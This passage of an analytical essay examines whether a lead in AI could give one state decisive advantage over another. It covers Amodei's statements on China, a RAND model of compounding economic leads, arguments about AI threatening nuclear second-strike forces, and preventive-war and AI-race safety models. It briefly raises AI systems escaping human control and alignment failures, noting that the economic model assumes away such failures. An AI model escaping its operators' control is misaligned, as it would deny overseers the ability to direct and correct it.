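By September 2026 Amodei had also proposed, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that democracies limit the pace of AI development and try to coordinate with China, without giving up the American lead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes and criticizes the passage on China, where Amodei argued that American companies could slow down only by as much as they were ahead. If Chinese projects took the lead, he warned, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Like Paul Nitze's argument about Soviet missiles, this is mainly a case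 against falling behind, and it does not show that democracies could use a lead to dominate China.

In a television interview that month, Amodei compared talks with China to American-Soviet arms control and described himself as generally hawkish on China (Fox News' *Anthropic CEO likens AI fight with China to Cold War* (2026)). The comparison is awkward for someone who wants to stay ahead, because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles when both could already retaliate, whereas China would be accepting a limit that kept it behind.

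Amodei restated his position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He still supported coordinating with China on safety and keeping American export controls. He now also proposed a legal speed limit to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems keep building better AI systems.

### Why a lead in warheads did not compound

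Having more nuclear warheads does not help a country invent the next type of weapon. The United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union when it tested the first full-scale hydrogen bomb in November 1952, but the Soviet Union tested a comparable design three years later. The Soviets had taken four years to match the first American atomic bomb, so the larger American arsenal had not made them slower to catch up.

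Extra warheads also added less and less damage, so a state that was behind could stop building once it was sure it could retaliate.

AI may differ from nuclear weapons in two ways. A better model can write code and run experiments for its successor, so an early lead could produce a larger one later. There may also be no level of AI capability at which a rival that is behind can stop and still be safe. If a lead in AI does not compound in this way, it is more like a lead in warheads, which may help in bargaining but does not keep a determined rival from catching up.

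AI has started to speed up its own development. In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that models were writing most of the code at major AI companies. In September he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation (Amodei). But Chinese developers can use AI for research too. For the gap to widen in proportion, the leader's AI has to speed up research more than the follower's slightly weaker AI does, and by enough to outweigh what the follower gains from copying.

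### A model of a growing lead

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, built a mathematical model for RAND of when a lead would grow and when it would fade. It has a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI (*x*), how widely their economies use it (*z*) and the hardware they have to run it (*h*). Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means equality, 0.7 means about two to one and 4.6 means a hundred to one. In simplified notation, the gaps change each year by these amounts once a head start has ended:

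- Technology: −*cx* + *b* × (the smaller of *z* and *h*)
- Deployment: *rx* − *dz*, with a further reduction if *z* is larger than *h*
- Hardware: *my* − *kh*, where *y* is the gap in income per person

The rates *c*, *d* and *k* measure how fast the follower catches up through copying, adoption and construction. The other rates push the leader and follower apart. Wider use of AI produces data and experience that improve it (*b*), better AI is worth using more widely (*r*), and higher income pays for more hardware (*m*). If better AI speeds up AI research enough to outweigh copying, *c* becomes negative and the technology gap widens by itself.

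When hardware is plentiful, the lead grows if *br* is greater than *cd*. Suppose the leader is twice as far along in both technology and deployment, which makes its income four times the follower's if investment adjusts quickly. Suppose also that *c* and *d* are both 0.2, so each gap would shrink by about a fifth a year if nothing reinforced it. If the feedbacks *b* and *r* are both 0.1, the income gap falls to two to one in seven years. If they are both 0.3, it grows to 16 to one in seven years and 256 to one in fourteen.

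The condition always holds if *c* is negative, because *d* is positive throughout the range Sytsma considered. Any lead then grows, however small.

A hardware shortage slows the leader but does not always help the follower. The leader can spend its higher income on more chips, use AI more widely, learn from that use and become richer still. With scarce hardware and fast investment, the lead grows if *bm* is greater than *c*(*k* − *m*). When *c* is 0.1, *k* is 0.15 and *m* is 0.1, which Sytsma equates with spending about 10 percent of national income on AI infrastructure, the lead grows if *b* is above 0.05. If *m* is only 0.02, *b* has to be above 0.65.

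### How often the lead became decisive

Nobody knows the true values of these rates, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges. Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with 500 for each combination of four head starts and two speeds of investment. During the head start, outside help let the leader gain ground at a random rate, and afterward this help faded. Sytsma singled out the runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. To get that far ahead, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower every year for 20 years.

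| Head start | Gap closes, fast investment | Gap closes, slow investment | Hundredfold gap, fast investment | Hundredfold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% | 22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 20% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% | 20% | 62% | 58% |

In the remaining runs, the gap was growing but had not reached a factor of 100. Most of these gaps were small, and after 20 years the leader's income was on average about 30 percent higher than the follower's.

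A longer head start made a hundredfold gap more common but hardly changed how often the two sides converged. In the model, whether a lead lasts depends on the feedbacks, and the head start mostly affects how large the lead is by year 20. If this is right, knowing whether China is four or nine months behind is less useful than knowing whether being ahead helps the leader pull further ahead.

Just over half of the runs, 2,024, reached a hundredfold gap. In 1,942 of these, AI progress was self-reinforcing, meaning that *c* was negative. Another 80 reached the gap by reinvesting income in hardware. Only two reached it through deployment and learning alone, because hardware shortages usually limited the expansion of deployment. A summary for general readers, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time of about 10 years with self-reinforcing progress and 14.5 years without it.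 The fastest cases took about three years.

The figure of one half depends heavily on the values Sytsma chose to include. Sytsma drew the technology gap's own growth rate from a range of −0.3 to 0.5, with every value equally likely, so about five-eighths of the runs, or 2,500, assumed self-reinforcing progress from the start. More than three-quarters of those runs ended in a hundredfold gap, compared with only about 5 percent of the other 1,500 or so. Someone who thinks AI progress has a one in five chance of reinforcing itself in this way would therefore expect a hundredfold gap in about 20 percent of cases rather than 50.

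The upper limit of 0.5 is partly a guess. Sytsma assumed that automated research would make software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress would matter for the economy, and that the leader would keep a quarter of its gain after others copied the rest. If the leader kept only a tenth, the limit would be about 0.2, and about 40 percent of the runs would have assumed self-reinforcing progress. The calculation also gives a constant rate at which the leader pulls away, but the model multiplies this rate by the size of the gap. As a result, a technology lead of more than about 2.7 to one grows faster in the model than the calculation supports, and a smaller lead grows more slowly.

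### How early the follower had to act

Sytsma reran the cases that had reached a hundredfold gap and let the follower respond once the leader's income was five times its own. The follower either tried to slow the leader's research and restrict its hardware ("full-stack denial") or tried to keep the leader's AI out of foreign markets ("ecosystem containment"). The table shows how often each response prevented a hundredfold gap within the 20 years.

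| Response | Strength | With self-reinforcing AI progress | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Weak | 3% | 30% |
| Denial | Medium | 6% | 68% |
| Denial | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Containment | Strong | 1% | 19% |

Even strong denial usually failed when progress was self-reinforcing, and failed attempts delayed the hundredfold gap by little more than a year. Strong denial worked about a quarter of the time if the follower acted well before the gap reached five to one. When progress was not self-reinforcing, the follower could wait longer, at least if its response was strong. The percentages in the last column come from only about 80 runs, so small differences among them mean little.

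It is unclear how a real follower would carry out such a policy of denial. Export controls on advanced chips are the obvious tool, but the United States uses them while it is ahead. China has no comparable control over the supply of advanced chips, though it could restrict minerals that chipmakers need. The leader in the model also does not respond, whereas a real government would probably retaliate or find other suppliers.

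### What the model leaves out

In the main version of the model, AI can do any work a person can. Sytsma also derived a version without this assumption and found that a lead could still become decisive, though the timing would probably change. As long as an economy depends heavily on human workers, more AI adds less to its output.

The model also has no alignment failures, so every AI system works reliably and does what its operators want. A country that lost control of its AI would not get the income that the model assigns to it. Bauschard makes the same criticism of Amodei, who warns that AI could escape human control but treats AI as an obedient tool of the state when discussing China.

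Other simplifications in the model probably make divergence look more extreme than it would be. The model keeps the follower's rate of catching up constant, though a country that is far behind often has more to copy. Sytsma acknowledges that if the rate rose as the gap grew, a lead that grows forever in the model could level off at some very large size. The model also leaves out allies who could help the follower, and trade that would let it buy the leader's AI services.

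The model also covers income rather than military power. A leader with a hundred times its rival's income could outspend it on almost anything, but might still be unable to disarm a nuclear-armed rival. The simulations support a narrower claim than Bostrom's: a small lead could grow into economic dominance if AI strongly reinforces its own progress, but probably would not otherwise.

### Why a lead might fade

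Most technological leads have faded because rivals copied the leader. Britain lost its monopoly on industrial machinery despite trying to keep it, and the United States lost its dominance in semiconductors. In January 2025, despite American export controls, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that appeared to match the best American ones at a fraction of the cost.

In the RAND model, however, a theft that closed the technology gap overnight would leave the gaps in hardware and deployment, and the leader's greater experience would then start to reopen the technology gap. This is one reason Anthropic cares so much about chips. Chhabra (2025) testified for the company at a Senate hearing that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor that could let China catch up. Imitation is therefore a better argument against a lasting lead in models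 than against one in computing power.

Slow deployment gives the follower time to catch up. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) considers a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at a human level on a wide variety of tasks. The AGI's owner would still have to find valuable uses for it, and those uses would have to be cheaper than the alternatives. New weapons would also need factories, energy and physical tests. According to estimates that Sytsma used, a chip factory takes two and a half to six and a half years to build. A software lead of a few months could disappear long before the leader had used it to build an arsenal. This argument is weaker for cyberattacks, which need no new factories.

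Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that the nature of war limits what a smarter or faster opponent can achieve. Armies avoid being predictable, so even a perfect strategist would often lose. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 was brilliant, but the attacking army could have been cut off if French and British generals had understood the plan sooner. An AGI might find the best available gamble and still lose. Intelligence also doesn't let an attacker get past a well-prepared defense without losses.

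Speed would help more, for example by letting drone swarms overwhelm local defenses. But in Ukraine both sides have countered new drones with jamming and netting, and any system that gives one army a large advantage becomes the enemy's main target. An army that relied on AI would have to keep replacing the machines it lost, so its factories' output would limit its advantage. Weisiger thinks AGI would outperform people most clearly in cyberattacks, but notes that some critical systems have no connection to outside networks. Nuclear retaliation would also limit a lead in AI as long as the rival's nuclear weapons survived.

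These are good reasons to doubt that a somewhat better AI would quickly decide a war between great powers. They are less convincing when the lead is very large, because the evidence comes from wars between armies with broadly similar technology. If one side could develop a new weapon in a week and the other needed a year to counter it, the pattern in Ukraine might not continue.

Great power also does not guarantee obedience. Mateusz points out that the United States failed to get the governments it wanted in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, although it was far stronger than its opponents. He also cites North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have driven off outsiders with Stone Age technology. The island is a poorer example than the wars, since no modern state has had much reason to subdue it. But the wars show how hard it is to govern a hostile country, and a state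 that wanted only to stop its rival from building advanced AI could do so without governing the rival's country.

How suddenly AI improves also matters. When Bostrom was writing, many people thought an AI might go from human level to far beyond it within hours or weeks, leaving every other project behind. Today's models need long and expensive training, so *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* predicts that this change will take months or years, with several projects improving at once. No project would then be likely to get far ahead of the rest. In the earlier example, if automated research only doubled the pace of progress, a six-month lead would be worth one year of ordinary progress instead of five.

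Progress may be uneven across fields too. Bauschard asks what a country would be leading in. The United States could have the best model for mathematics while China was ahead in robotics, and a ranking would not show which country could defeat the other. It would be more worrying if a Chinese system could break into American weapons networks that American systems could not defend. That advantage could matter a great deal even if the two countries' best models were equally good overall.

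If every leading developer obeyed Amodei's proposed speed limit on recursive self-improvement, progress would slow and a small lead would be less likely to compound, so the follower would have less to fear from it. If only American companies obeyed, a Chinese developer could become the first whose lead compounds.

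## Could an AI lead disable a rival's nuclear forces?

As long as China can retaliate after any American attack, even a huge American lead in AI gives the United States only limited power over it. If China's survival were threatened, its leaders could threaten American cities in return. But if the lead let the United States destroy or block China's nuclear weapons, it would amount to nuclear primacy, and China would have little to bargain with. The same would be true of the United States if China held the lead. The argument over whether an AI lead can be decisive therefore depends heavily on the older argument over whether a state can disarm a nuclear rival.

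According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a state must reduce the harm it expects from retaliation to a level it can accept in order to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described three ways to do that on the 80,000 Hours podcast in November 2025. The state could destroy the rival's weapons before launch, cut the communications that carry launch orders, or shoot the weapons down in flight. Lalwani and Winter-Levy doubted that AI would make any of these reliable enough.

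### Fearon's case that retaliation survives

The political scientist James Fearon reached a similar conclusion in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", his chapter in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. He argues that if people may credit AI with any power, such as brainwashing a country's leaders, no policy could protect anyone, and nuclear weapons might not be among the biggest worries. He therefore looks for things that even a superintelligence could not do. It could not predict which of several plans a general had chosen by tossing a coin in private, or whether it will rain in Beijing on a particular day next year, because the weather depends on too many small events that nobody can observe.

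A disarming strike faces similar limits. The attacker has to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at about the same time, which takes thousands of steps by sensors, missiles and people. Suppose 1,000 of these steps are essential and each succeeds or fails independently. If each step works 99.99 percent of the time, the strike has a 90 percent chance of success. At 99.9 percent per step, the chance falls to 37 percent, and at 99 percent it is about one in 23,000.

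Planners can improve these odds with backups, such as a second warhead for each silo. They would still need to know how reliable each step was, and no state can rehearse an attack on its rival's whole arsenal. Engineers can correct faults in an air traffic system as they appear because it runs every day, but a first strike happens only once. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the chance of success. This is his best argument, because it does not assume that AI will stay weak.

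The rival would also respond, often cheaply. It could build decoys, move its launchers at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks, none of which requires advanced AI. Andrew Lim, who has written with Fearon about missile forces, suggested to him that countries could put missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy navies could not hunt them.

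Even a perfect missile shield would not rule out retaliation, because states can deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Fearon points to Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo, and thinks a desperate state might smuggle weapons into its rival's territory in advance. Such methods could preserve a state's ability to retaliate, but they would be dangerous, because a government has less control over weapons far from home and their discovery could start a war.

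Fearon's main example is North Korea, which has 7 percent of the American population and 2 percent of China's. Winter-Levy estimates that the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over it, ten times the income gap that was decisive in Sytsma's simulations. Yet the two countries have not been able to stop North Korea's nuclear program, let alone remove its government.

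The example of North Korea shows that great wealth does not by itself overcome a small nuclear force. It is weaker evidence about disarming strikes, because the United States has never attempted one. North Korea can also bombard Seoul with conventional weapons, and its government survived for decades before its first nuclear test in 2006.

Fearon allows that an AI lead could still help a state win territory that its rival values less than survival. He gives the example of China using better targeting to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. The gains from an AI lead could therefore be large, even if the threat of nuclear retaliation limits them.

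### Why better sensors may not be enough

In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), RAND's Edward Geist argues that military leaders' long-standing hopes of using sensors and computers to reveal everything on a battlefield keep failing for reasons that more powerful computers cannot remove. Ronald Fogelman, the US Air Force chief of staff, expressed such a hope in 1996 when he predicted that within about thirty years it would be possible to find and target anything that moved on the earth's surface.

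Lin (2025) explains two of these reasons in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of the book. The first is that data can be wrong or planted by the enemy. A computer needs a theory of which data to ignore, and it cannot safely get that theory from the same unreliable data.

The second reason is the amount of computing required. If sensors detect ten objects, each of which could be a real launcher or a decoy, there are 1,024 possible combinations. With 20 objects there are more than a million, and with 100 about 10^30. If the sensors can identify each object separately, the computer can ignore most combinations. But if interpreting one sensor report depends on the others, the work can grow much faster than the available computing power.

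Lin notes that this result describes the worst case and that real battlefields may usually be easier. Computers can also find approximate answers with far less work. These are fair objections to a general claim about war, but they apply less to a disarming strike. Winter-Levy notes that one missile submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so a strike would fail even if the search found nine submarines out of ten. The defender will also deliberately try to create the worst case.

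AI could help a defender deceive an attacker about its nuclear forces. Geist calls systems that do this "fog-of-war machines". In *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, a review of Geist's book, Karadeniz (2025) counts the idea among the book's most inventive. A defender knows its own forces and can test its deceptions against them, while the attacker has to guess what it is looking at.

Geist goes furthest, suggesting that some of these search problems may be impossible to solve in any useful time. Winter-Levy was not sure he would go that far. The threat of retaliation can still deter an attack without proof that the search is impossible, as long as the attacker cannot be confident that it has found all of its rival's nuclear forces.

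### Would a president believe the machine?

Lalwani asked listeners to imagine officials telling the president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. To act on this, the president would have to believe that the system had identified every decoy, and risk American cities on that belief. Leaders who cared most about limiting damage might accept less certainty in a crisis, but would be very unlikely to in peacetime.

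An attacker also could not be sure that an attack on the rival's communications would prevent retaliation. Winter-Levy considered cyberattacks the most plausible way for AI to threaten a rival's ability to retaliate, and also the hardest to assess. The attacker could not test its software on the real networks without risking discovery, and even a successful attack might only delay retaliation. British submarines, for example, carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". By most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and the general staff did not respond, it would pass launch authority to other officers.

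Winter-Levy and Lalwani were less confident about what would happen if AI improved very quickly, because states might then need longer to protect their weapons than their rivals needed to threaten them. Winter-Levy argued that a rival could see new equipment but might not notice better analysis of data that the United States already collects. Fearon's argument relies on countermeasures, which a state may not take if it does not know it has become vulnerable. The attacker would still have to trust an untested system, but the defender would have lost much of its chance to make an attack harder.

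### Pimpale and the cost-exchange ratio

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that the obstacles to a disarming strike are mainly financial. An attacker would have to find submarines and mobile launchers, destroy silos before their missiles were launched, stop any surviving weapons from reaching their targets, and overcome the taboo on using nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks the necessary sensors, weapons and defenses are physically possible but have been too expensive to build on the required scale. He expects that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture by the mid-2030s.

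Pimpale's argument uses the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of an extra weapon with what the other side must spend to neutralize it. McNamara made the same kind of comparison when he considered defending American cities. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so every dollar spent on missiles requires ten dollars of defense. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, every dollar spent on missiles requires only ten cents of defense. The rival could no longer restore its deterrent simply by building more missiles.

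The example depends on the interceptor's price falling a hundredfold, but Pimpale forecasts only a tenfold fall, to $1 million, the same price as the missile. The example also assumes that one interceptor is enough to stop a missile. Pimpale's longer version of the argument, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, gives existing American interceptors a 55 percent chance of success. At that rate, if misses are independent, the defense needs six interceptors for a 99 percent chance of stopping one warhead. If the missile also releases nine decoys that the defense cannot tell from the warhead, it needs sixty interceptors.

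The table shows the cost of stopping one $1 million missile with a single warhead.

| Price of an interceptor | One interceptor | Six interceptors | Sixty interceptors, with nine decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $10 million | $60 million | $600 million |
| $1 million | $1 million | $6 million | $60 million |
| $100,000 | $100,000 | $600,000 | $6 million |

Even if the defense became a hundred times cheaper, it would still cost more than a missile with good decoys. AI might make interceptors more accurate or better at recognizing decoys, which would reduce the number needed. Pimpale also proposes keeping tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. Most of them would be over other parts of the earth when a missile was launched, so the defender would have to buy many for each one in the right place.

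A first strike would improve the cost ratio for the attacker. If it destroyed 90 percent of the rival's missiles, the rival would have to build ten more missiles, at a cost of $10 million, for one more to survive. Six interceptors would cost the attacker only $6 million, but it would also have to pay for the weapons that destroyed the other nine missiles.

The ratio also matters less if one side is much richer. Spending six dollars for every dollar the rival spends would ruin a country of equal wealth, but one with a hundred times the rival's income could afford it. An AI lead that produced such wealth could threaten deterrence even if the ratio never shifted in the leader's favor. So far, Fearon's North Korean example counts against this.

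### Factories and the rival's reply

Pimpale examined the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, to show that AI could make weapons cheaper. Research and development made up 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 percent. The remaining 31 to 51 percent went to producing and delivering what they sold.

Even if AI made all research, administration and sales free, total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. Production costs would also have to drop by 68 to 80 percent for a tenfold fall, and by 97 or 98 percent for the hundredfold fall in his example.

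Pimpale replies that production also includes a lot of engineering and paperwork. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost over $100,000 though its parts may cost only a few thousand. Making thousands of identical devices would also spread the cost of designing and testing them. A tenfold cost reduction is plausible for some components, but this is not evidence that a complete interceptor could become a hundred times cheaper. Pimpale's forecast does not rely on better robots, which could reduce production costs further.

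Pimpale estimates that a country would need two to five years to turn a sufficient AI lead into a usable capability. A rival seven months behind would reach the leader's original level of AI long before the project was finished, and could then use that AI to make its own missiles and decoys more cheaply. The plan therefore works only if the lead grows or the rival is too poor or slow to apply the AI it has. He accepts that a small lead would make the task harder, but thinks AI that helps improve itself could widen the lead.

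His timetable for AI may be too slow. He expected AI to complete multi-day software tasks in the early 2030s, but by late 2026 AI agents were often finishing tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The timetable for hardware is harder to shorten. If experiments take up a fifth of a project's time and AI cannot speed them up, the project would go only five times as fast even if AI did all the design work instantly.

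The rival would probably see a buildup of this size and have years to respond. Pimpale concedes that states usually find it easier to preserve their ability to retaliate than to build a defense against retaliation, but he argues that the leader's better AI could help it answer each countermeasure faster. That advantage would help most in contests between complicated systems and less against extra tunnels or cheap decoys, which the rival could build without much research.

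He is also pessimistic about treaties, because a country about to gain primacy has little reason to give it up. The ABM Treaty fits his view, since both sides accepted the same limit. But a leading country that doubted it could build a force able to disarm its rival would have more reason to bargain than he suggests.

### Submarines and faster science

Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces for an attacker to disable. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) describes how AI might expose them by combining data from many sensors and recognizing faint patterns, especially in narrow waters that some submarines have to cross. But AI would not remove the limits on batteries, the size of underwater vehicles and communication through water. Mobile launchers pose a different problem because they may move after a sensor finds them and before a weapon arrives.

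Winter-Levy cited an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next twenty years. That is less reassuring for a navy whose new submarines will be in service for twice as long. In *AI and International Security* (2026), OpenAI's Pruet, Makanju and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. By 2040, sensing would have made a century's worth of progress at the old pace, and the last of the twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines would not yet have made its first deployment. Sensing technology would already be fifty years ahead of what planners expected by the end of that submarine's life.

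The tenfold pace is an assumption, and Pruet and colleagues report wide disagreement about it. Microsoft's chief executive wants to compress 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science into 25. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan warn that AI could slow science by improving the predictions of incorrect theories, leading researchers to keep those theories longer. AI's discoveries in mathematics make faster science more plausible, but a navy would still have to build a new sensor, test it at sea and deploy it. The same century of science would also produce quieter submarines and better decoys.

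The example is more convincing as a warning about timing, because a navy cannot redesign a submarine as quickly as its rival can improve the software that searches for it. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) raises the same concern about strategic weapons in general, though it says constant innovation could probably preserve the ability to retaliate, at the risk of an arms race. A state with several kinds of nuclear forces would be safer, because it could add decoys or mobile launchers while it waited for new submarines.

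### Acting before the capability exists

Fearon and Pimpale disagree about whether AI will end mutual vulnerability, but both think the fear of losing a deterrent is dangerous in itself. Pimpale expects that merely believing AI threatens their forces would lead major powers to enlarge their arsenals, shorten the time for decisions and rely more on launch on warning. Fearon accepts that efforts to restore a weakened deterrent could create new dangers, and that in a crisis each side's fear of a first strike could increase the other's.

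A small change in the share of its warheads that a state expects to survive an attack could greatly change the size of the arsenal it needs. If a state wants 50 warheads to survive and expects a tenth of its force to do so, it needs 500. If it starts to fear that only a twentieth would survive, it needs 1,000, even if its rival's AI cannot find any additional launchers.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller and Miles Brundage warn that a state that fears its rival could disarm it might attack first, even if the rival could not. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a similar point about the impression that an adversary can locate nuclear forces.

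Horowitz argues that states with little confidence in their second-strike capability are more likely to use AI in risky ways. In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American missile attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report to be an error and told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. A government that expected to lose its weapons within minutes might leave an officer no time for such a judgment, or remove the officer from the decision. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, with Dead Hand as a precedent.

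Some countermeasures that would preserve the ability to retaliate are much riskier than others. Decoys and deeper tunnels make an attack harder without making a launch more likely. Giving junior commanders authority to fire brings back the risk of accidents that Wohlstetter warned about, and Winter-Levy thought that even driving mobile launchers faster would add to that risk.

The leading country may struggle to calm these fears, because it would have to show that its AI cannot find its rival's weapons. That could reveal how its intelligence services work, and the rival might still suspect it of hiding its best system. Lalwani advised governments to at least be careful about describing AI as a race for a wonder weapon. Such talk could provoke a rival to build more weapons, as Khrushchev's boasts about his missiles did.

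## If the prize is decisive, is a narrow gap or a wide one more dangerous?

If the winner of an AI race could dominate the loser, a wide gap would give the trailing state more reason to attack, and a narrow gap would give both states more reason to neglect safety. Narrowing the gap to prevent an attack can therefore make an accident more likely, while widening it to allow time for safety can provoke an attack. Which danger is greater depends largely on how bad each government thinks coming second would be.

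### Attacking before it is too late

James Fearon, who doubts that AI can end nuclear retaliation, explained decades earlier why a state might attack a rival that is gaining strength. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) asks why states ever fight, since war harms both sides and some peaceful settlement would leave both better off. One of his answers is that a state that is growing stronger cannot commit to keeping such a settlement. Once it is stronger, it can demand more, and no higher authority can hold it to its earlier promise. Its rival may do better by fighting before then.

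In a simplified version of this commitment problem, a state that is about to fall behind attacks when

*p* − *c* > *s*

Here *p* is its chance of winning a war now, *c* is the cost of the war, and *s* is the share of the stakes it expects to keep after falling behind. The stakes total 1.

| Chance of winning | Cost of war | Value of attacking | Share after falling behind | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
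| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Peace |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.05 | Attack |
| 0.4 | 1 | −0.6 | 0.05 | Peace |

A state should not fight a war worth 0.2 to it if it expects to keep half of what is at stake without fighting, but it should if it expects to keep only 5 percent. At a cost of 1, the war would destroy as much as the state could win, as a nuclear war might, and attacking is then worse than accepting almost nothing.

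A superpower that fell behind in warheads could still expect to keep most of what it had, as long as it could retaliate, whereas a decisive AI lead would push the loser's share toward zero.

The rising state could try to prevent a war by making concessions before its rival falls behind. Suppose the dispute is over ten years of benefits and the rival will fall behind in one year. The most the rising state can offer is all the benefits for the first year, after which the rival gets 5 percent a year. That totals 1.45 years of benefits, but a war is worth 2 years of benefits to the rival. If the rival had two years before it fell behind, the offer would rise to 2.4 and could prevent the war. A sudden jump in AI capability is therefore more dangerous than a slow rise to the same level.

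Suppose a government is unsure whether AI will be decisive, and would keep 5 percent if its rival's lead proved decisive and half if it did not. When war costs 0.2, attacking is better only if the government thinks a decisive lead is more than 67 percent likely. At a cost of 0.1, the threshold falls to 44 percent, and at any cost above 0.35 the government should never attack.

The damage a war would do is uncertain too. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a rival might attack American data centers with cyberweapons or conventional missiles and hope to keep the war limited. If the damage is 0.2 from a limited war and 1 from a nuclear war, and the attacker would otherwise keep only 5 percent, attacking is better as long as the chance of nuclear escalation is below about 19 percent. Nuclear weapons might therefore fail to prevent a limited attack if the attacker thought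 escalation was unlikely.

A wider gap gives the follower more reason to attack the leader's data centers, but only up to a point. A state whose AI is far behind may still have missiles and submarines that give it a good chance of destroying them. If the leader's AI could already partly defend against the attack, the chance of success might fall from 0.4 to 0.2, and the follower would gain nothing by attacking. The gap is most dangerous when the follower can foresee its defeat and the leader can't yet stop an attack.

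A narrowing gap can also tempt the leader to attack if a follower is catching up quickly and the leader expects to be overtaken. Some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it built up a nuclear arsenal because they feared their country would lose its lead.

Fearon's main historical example is 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Even if a stronger Russia never attacked Germany or Austria-Hungary, it could have pursued a more aggressive policy in the Balkans, and Austria would have had to accept it. No one could have enforced a Russian promise of restraint. Fearon thinks this fear made Germany much more willing to risk war, although he doubts that it caused the war by itself. The historian A.J.P. Taylor went further and argued that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

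Powell (2006) argues that disputes over prizes that seem impossible to divide are really commitment problems. A decisive lead in AI seems to be such a prize, because only one state can have it. Two governments could agree to build superintelligence together or to share what it produces, but whichever government ended up controlling it could break the agreement. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war before any state has built it.

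### Cutting corners in a close race

In the best-known formal model of carelessness, a wide lead is safer than a narrow one. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins.

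The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding a disaster. A team that wins with a safety level of 0.8 has a 20 percent chance of causing one, which would be worth 0 to every team. A successful AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each loser, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 1, a successful AI is worth 0 to the losers, the same as a disaster.

If two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader wins, and its safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the lead is 0.2 and the enmity is 0.5, for example, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The follower could win only by cutting its own safety below 0.2, and winning that way would be worth less than 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win gives it a 40 percent chance of an outcome worth 0.5, which is worth 0.2 on average, so it has no reason to cut its safety that far.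 If the leader were any more careful, the follower would overtake it.

With the same lead and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety would fall to 0.2, leaving an 80 percent chance of disaster. With a lead of 1, the leader could take complete precautions at either level of enmity.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more about the race can make it more dangerous. The table applies their formulas to two teams, each with a capability equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum. The higher the maximum, the more skill matters relative to cutting corners.

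| Enmity | Maximum capability | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The percentages are chances of disaster. In the first row, teams that know nothing take complete precautions, because cutting corners would raise their chance of winning too little to justify the risk. When capabilities become public, a leader that sees a close rival has to cut corners to stay ahead. More information generally makes disaster more likely, but in the last row, where enmity is low and skill matters little, teams are safer knowing everything than knowing only their own capability.

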